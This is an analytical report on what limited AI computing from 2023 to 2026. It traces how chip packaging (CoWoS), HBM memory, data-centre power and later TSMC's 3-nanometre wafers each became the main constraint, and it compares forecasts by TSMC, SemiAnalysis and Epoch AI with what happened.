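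A chip designer such as Nvidia can use the output of a supplier's new HBM line only after approving the product. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* explains that each stack has to pass tests of its timing and its fit with a particular accelerator. HBM production also takes wafers away from ordinary memory. Micron told investors in March 2024 that HBM3E needed about three times as many wafers as DDR5, the standard server memory, to store the same amount of data.

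On the same call, Micron said that its HBM was sold out for 2024 and that it had already allocated most of its 2025 supply. SK Hynix said in May that it had sold all its HBM for 2024 and almost all for 2025. These statements are weaker evidence of a shortage than they sound, because memory makers sell HBM on long contracts and can be sold out a year ahead without turning any customers away. Still, a chip designer that decided in mid-2024 to make more accelerators could expect little extra memory from either company before 2026.

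### The Blackwell delay

In 2024 Nvidia ran into a different packaging problem. Silicon interposers are thin enough to crack, and larger ones are more likely to. TSMC's machines can print an area of 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. TSMC had joined several such areas to make an interposer 3.5 times the size of one for AMD's MI300, and Patel and colleagues thought this might be close to the limit.

For larger packages, TSMC developed CoWoS-L, which replaces the sheet of silicon with layers of wiring and embeds small silicon bridges where two chips need a dense connection. The materials expand by different amounts when they heat up, so the package can warp. Patel and colleagues believed that warping had already led AMD to give up on using CoWoS-R, another version without a full silicon interposer, in the MI300.

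Nvidia chose CoWoS-L for Blackwell. In August 2024 it said it had changed one of the masks used to print the processor so that more of the chips would be usable, and that production would ramp up in the quarter from November to January. SemiAnalysis traced the trouble to warping in the new package. Jensen Huang said in October that a design flaw had lowered the yield and was entirely Nvidia's fault. Both accounts can be true, since a designer has to fit the processor's upper layers to the package. The delay was short, and Nvidia reported about $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the November–January quarter.

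The new package also made the total number of CoWoS wafers a less reliable guide to supply, because spare capacity on a line for the older version, CoWoS-S, could not be used for Blackwell until TSMC converted the line.

### How the forecasts turned out

TSMC kept pushing back the date when it expected CoWoS supply to meet demand. In July 2023 Wei expected the shortage to ease towards the end of 2024, while Liu's estimate of a year and a half, counted from September, meant about March 2025. By January 2024 TSMC was doubling output, and Wei thought the shortage would probably last into 2025, according to Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. In April he said capacity would probably more than double that year and TSMC was also using outside packaging firms, but this was still not enough. By July he hoped supply would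 match demand in 2025 or 2026. In October, according to TrendForce, the company expected to double capacity in both 2024 and 2025 and still fall short of demand.

The first sign of relief came in April 2025, when Wei said demand had been "almost insane" and was now "a little bit better". He was still doubling capacity that year and expected 2026 to be more balanced, according to AllMind AI.

TSMC underestimated demand for AI processors. In July 2023 it forecast that those used in servers would grow to a low-teens percentage of its revenue over five years. Nine months later, it expected them to reach that share in 2024 and to pass 20% by 2028 (TSMC, 2024). Because demand grew so much faster than forecast, TSMC could add capacity faster than it had planned and still not have enough.

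In late July 2023, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis came closer, forecasting that GPU shortages would last through the second quarter of 2024. Waits for many H100 buyers fell slightly sooner, by early 2024, but shortages lasted longer than forecast for companies that wanted tens of thousands of chips in one place.

H100s could become easier to buy before TSMC had enough CoWoS capacity to meet demand. The supply of H100s depended on how many Nvidia chose to make, and it improved further when companies resold chips they had hoarded. That capacity, however, had to serve every leading accelerator, including the larger ones that designers were preparing for 2025.

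CoWoS supply still fell short of demand in early 2026. TechSoda, citing TrendForce, puts the gap at about 20% at the start of that year, narrowing to about 10% by the end, with HBM by then the tighter limit. The 20% gap is the same size as the one Liu estimated in 2023, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and TSMC had more than five times as much packaging capacity by 2026.

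## 2024–2025: power and buildings become the main worry

Early in 2024, while CoWoS capacity was still very short, Elon Musk told the Bosch Connected World conference that the industry would next run out of transformers, which step the grid's high voltage down to a level that equipment can use, and then of electricity. His forecast for 2025 was that "they just can't find enough electricity to run all the chips".

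Musk also said that AI computing power was growing tenfold every six months. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) mostly agreed with him about the coming shortages but called his growth figure far too high. It estimated growth of 50–60% a quarter since early 2023, or about 2.3 to 2.6 times every six months, because supplies of CoWoS and HBM could not expand any faster.

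SemiAnalysis published their article on 13 March 2024 under a subtitle that called AI "Limited By Datacenters Not Chips". This and what they wrote about CoWoS and HBM can both be true, because packaging and memory limited how many accelerators the world could make, while some buyers had too little suitable space for the ones they were about to receive. The subtitle was also partly a forecast, since Patel and colleagues expected chip supply to improve in 2024 and thought cloud companies that had been slow to plan for AI would then run out of data centres.

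Much of the existing data centre space did not suit AI. An Nvidia server with eight H100s needs 10.2 kilowatts, and most colocation data centres, which rent space to other companies, could supply only about 12 kilowatts to a rack, enough for one such server. Operators could leave some racks empty and use their power for neighbouring racks, but that spreads the GPUs out, and a training cluster works best with every rack within about 30 metres of the centre of the network. Rebuilding an old site for denser racks was expensive and sometimes impossible. Meta stopped work on some planned data centres to redesign them for AI.

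### Why delivery matters more than price

Patel and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,480 H100s needs 1,389 watts per GPU. The chip itself accounts for 700 watts, and the rest goes to CPUs, memory, storage and networking.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Critical IT power | 20,480 GPUs × 1,389 W | 28.4 MW |
| Average use by the computing equipment | 28.4 MW × 80% | 22.8 MW |
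| Average draw from the grid, with cooling and losses | 22.8 MW × 1.25 | 28.4 MW |
| Electricity in a year | 28.4 MW × 8,760 hours | about 249,000 MWh |
| Annual bill | 249,000 MWh × $83 | $20.7 million |

A site has to cope with moments when all the equipment runs at once, so it needs a supply of about 35.6 megawatts, a quarter more than the average draw. The first and third results match only because the factors of 80% and 1.25 cancel out.

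Electricity costs little compared with the chips. At $30,000 each, the GPUs would cost about $614 million, and a year's electricity, at about $1,000 per GPU, adds little more than 3% to that. If the owner expects a GPU to be useful for five years, each year of its life costs $6,000, so leaving it in a warehouse for two months wastes as much money as a year's electricity costs. The owner would do better to pay double for power today than to wait three months for power at the normal price.

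Rabobank puts the cost of on-site generation at $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 for grid alternatives, but estimates that power makes up only 10–15% of the total cost of owning a data centre.

### Zuckerberg's forecast and a forum post

In April 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg* that the GPU shortage was easing and that companies would "run into energy constraints" before they ran out of reasons to invest. Many data centres drew 50 to 100 megawatts, a big one drew perhaps 150, and nobody had yet built a one-gigawatt data centre. He was concerned about time, because power plants and transmission lines need permits and take many years, and he did not expect money alone to speed them up.

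Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported the interview as confirmation that energy constraints "have become the largest bottleneck" to building AI data centres. Zuckerberg's remarks partly supported this, since he also said Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. But he did not rank energy above everything else that was scarce in 2024, and Meta was still taking delivery of GPUs that year.

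The worry also reached the online forum LessWrong, where *Actually, Power Plants May Be an AI Training Bottleneck* (Lao Mein, 2024) assumed that American data centres would install five million H100s a year from 2024 to 2026, each needing two kilowatts. Those 15 million GPUs would need 30 gigawatts, about 6% of average American electricity generation. Gas plants take two to three years to build, so developers would have had to start building most of the plants needed almost at once.

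This comparison makes the problem look harder than it was, because American power stations can produce much more than they do on average. Epoch AI puts average output in 2023 at 477 gigawatts and installed capacity at about 1,200. Wind and solar farms cannot run on demand, and the grid needs some plants in reserve for the busiest hours, but much of the capacity is idle for most of the year.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

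In August 2024 Epoch AI published a study of which input would run short next if developers tried to keep increasing the computation in their largest training runs fourfold each year until 2030. GPT-4 had probably taken about 2e25 arithmetic operations (FLOP), a 2 followed by 25 zeros, and the largest run by mid-2024 about 5e25. Six more years of fourfold growth would multiply that by about 4,100, to 2e29 FLOP, or 10,000 times GPT-4.

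Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2e29 FLOP by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts with cooling and other overhead. The larger run would take 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving roughly 200 times Meta's 27 megawatts, or about 6 gigawatts.

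They then estimated how much power one company could get. If American data-centre capacity grew by 15% a year, it would reach about 90 gigawatts in 2030, and ordinary computing would use 60. The largest AI company might control a third of the remaining 30 and use 80% of its share for a single training run. The run would then have about 8 gigawatts, spread over several sites, which would be just enough.

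The paper gives similar estimates for the other inputs, including the time signals take to pass through a very large model, which limits how much training fits into a few months.

| Limit | Largest feasible training run in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
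| Signal delays | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI concluded that packaging and HBM were limiting chip production in 2024, but that power would probably be the first limit reached by 2030, followed by chips. Its estimated ranges for power and chips overlap a great deal, so the ranking is weak.

Epoch AI's forecast also made the cautious assumption that the power supply would grow only as fast as utilities and independent analysts expected, leaving out what AI companies might pay to add. Its researchers estimated that funding new gas plants would raise the cost of the hardware by only about 20%, or 40% by 2030, and that suppliers could add 100 gigawatts with three to five years' notice. They called power "more malleable" than chip production. The forecast therefore gives a good idea of what would happen if AI companies relied on the grid as planned, but they had strong reasons to pay for additional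 power.

### Microsoft's unused chips

By the end of 2024, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said his company was short of power but no longer short of chips. Amazon's Andy Jassy told analysts in July 2025 that power was the biggest constraint, though chips and other server parts also ran short at times. In October he said that power might be the industry's bottleneck for now and that chips could replace it later.

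By then, policy researchers and banks were giving the same explanation. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that a Deloitte industry survey had found grid stress to be the main obstacle to new data centres, and that Goldman Sachs called power a "critical bottleneck". Anthropic, an AI developer that itself needed more computing power, estimated in July that American AI would require at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. American electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades, so utilities were no longer used to building quickly.

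The most quoted evidence came in autumn 2025, when Nadella said Microsoft had chips it could not plug in because it lacked enough warm shells (data center buildings ready for equipment) close to power. This is stronger evidence than a forecast or a survey because it means chip supply was not what limited Microsoft at the time.

Nadella was describing a shortage of finished buildings with a power supply, although people often cite his remark as proof that America was running out of electricity. Such a shortage can occur when a data centre is waiting for a substation, even if the utility has spare generation elsewhere in the state. It can also occur when builders fall behind, or when a company orders its chips and its buildings on schedules that do not match. Nadella did not say how many chips were waiting or for how long, so the size of the problem is unknown, and one company's unused chips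 are weak evidence of whether other companies had enough.

Microsoft also had a reason not to build too many shells in advance. Nadella said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Nvidia's Vera Rubin Ultra would have very different power density and cooling needs from earlier chips, so he did not want to build every site to one specification. He preferred to add capacity gradually rather than build it all at once and be "stuck with it". Gradual building makes sense when each generation of chips needs a different building, but it leaves fewer spare buildings when a large delivery of chips arrives early.

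### Can AI companies build around the grid?

Requests to connect to the grid rose quickly. According to Generate Capital's *December 2025 Newsletter* (2025), companies were seeking about 226 gigawatts of large connections in Texas, up from 63 a year earlier, and data centres made up 73% of the requests. The total includes duplicates, but even the serious projects had to wait in the queue.

PJM, which operates the grid in the region around Pennsylvania and Virginia, the country's busiest for data centres, was struggling to plan for their growth. The Information reports that none of 12 proposals for dealing with it won approval. PJM's December 2025 auction to secure supply for the year from June 2027 fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target. Electrical transformers were hard to get too. An OpenAI manager told The Information that the company had almost considered assembling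 its own. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts the wait for transformers at four to five years, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom.

NYU DRI also reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. SemiAnalysis disputed the stronger claim that half had been cancelled. Unlike a cancelled site, a delayed one still adds capacity when it opens.

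Those who doubt that electricity is a hard limit accept that grid connections are slow. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity but struggles to get it to the data centres. One option is to use grid capacity that is idle outside peak hours. CFR cites a Duke University report that found existing grids could take roughly 100 gigawatts of new demand without new power plants or lines, provided that the new users cut their consumption for short periods when the grid is busiest. Data centres could do this by switching to backup generators or pausing some work. To use this capacity, utilities and regulators would have to offer connections on these terms, and data-centre owners would have to accept the interruptions.

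The other way is to generate power on site. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers could build gas or solar plants in under two years, although solar plants need batteries or another source of power at night. By 2026 most developers were choosing gas. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counted 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site equipment to serve AI data centres, about 20 of them from the second quarter of 2026. Long waits for large turbines had pushed buyers towards smaller machines. The number of manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres rose from 12 to 22 in a year. OpenAI was about to open a 1.4-gigawatt site in Texas that runs on more than 500 gas engines.

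Holbrook and colleagues estimated that an on-site power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. They calculated that each gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year from selling access to AI models, at a gross margin above 90%, so the plant would pay for itself in about 20 days. That revenue figure is optimistic, but at a tenth of it and the same margin, the plant would still pay for itself in about seven months.

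Far less of this equipment was running than was on order. Holbrook and colleagues expected on-site plants to power about 3 gigawatts of American computing equipment by the end of 2026. The 75 gigawatts on order would support less than that amount of computing, since an off-grid site needs spare generators and power for cooling. Developers need gas pipelines, skilled workers, and air-pollution permits, which can take a year or more even in the fastest states. Lenders want to see a customer's contract before they pay for equipment, but customers want to see the equipment before they sign. Pipeline delays held up a 1.3-gigawatt Oracle site, and some developers whose projects had failed were reselling their turbines.

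By December 2025, Epoch AI itself had become less worried about power. Anson Ho and colleagues argued that month, in a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, that power was "less of a bottleneck than you think". Growth since the 2024 forecast supports them. That forecast started from 3 gigawatts of AI data centres in North America at the end of 2023 and projected that American AI would reach 30 by 2030. Epoch AI now estimates that worldwide AI data centre capacity was about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025. If America had half of this, a share Epoch AI has used in its projections, it had grown from 3 gigawatts to about 15 in two years, when the forecast implied between 6 and 7. The new total may count cooling and chips that were not yet running, so the real difference could be smaller, but it is too large for utilities' growth plans to have been a firm limit.

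Difficulty getting power delayed AI computing in 2025, and at some sites it was the binding constraint. The critics have a stronger case about later years, because companies that ordered equipment in time could pay to avoid much of the delay.

### 2026: silicon runs short

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues wrote that the industry was "firmly in the silicon shortage phase", citing shortages of memory and of wafers made on N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

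N3 had mostly served phones and personal computers. In 2026 Nvidia's Rubin, Google's latest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 were moving to it or increasing production on it, along with the processors and networking chips that go in the same racks. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Epoch AI's figure of about 12% for 2025 covered only accelerators and included the 5-nanometre process, so comparing the two estimates overstates how fast AI's share rose. Still, other customers no longer had a large pool of wafers for AI companies to bid for.

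TSMC had been slow to prepare. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's investment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, and new fabs take years. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some production steps to other fabs. The CoWoS shortage was easing by then, partly because Amkor, ASE and Intel could take on some of the packaging.

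Memory makers also had less reason to favour AI. HBM had usually been more profitable than ordinary memory, so they had switched production to it, but by early 2026 ordinary memory had become so expensive that it could earn them as much or more. A 10% fall in phone and computer shipments would free only about 3% of the world's memory supply for other uses.

As evidence of scarcity, Chiam and colleagues noted that H100 rents were rising although the chip was almost two generations old, and that every specialist cloud company they asked was sold out. This shows that working computers were scarce, but a power shortage would also have raised rents. TSMC's full N3 lines are better evidence of a chip shortage, because customers wanted wafers that TSMC could not make. Chiam and colleagues also listed data centres and power as two other major constraints, so they were not claiming that the power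 shortage was over.

Computing capacity kept growing throughout. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. SemiAnalysis's figure of 50–60% a quarter for 2023 and early 2024 equals about 5.1- to 6.6-fold a year, so growth had slowed considerably if the two measures are comparable. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens from AI models was rising much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

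More chips also needed more electricity. Epoch AI finds that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so 2.5 times as much computing power needs roughly 1.8 times as much electricity. Hyperscalers that could not get enough chips in 2026 therefore still had to secure power for the ones they expected later. Holbrook and colleagues report that Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site generating capacity between January and early September.
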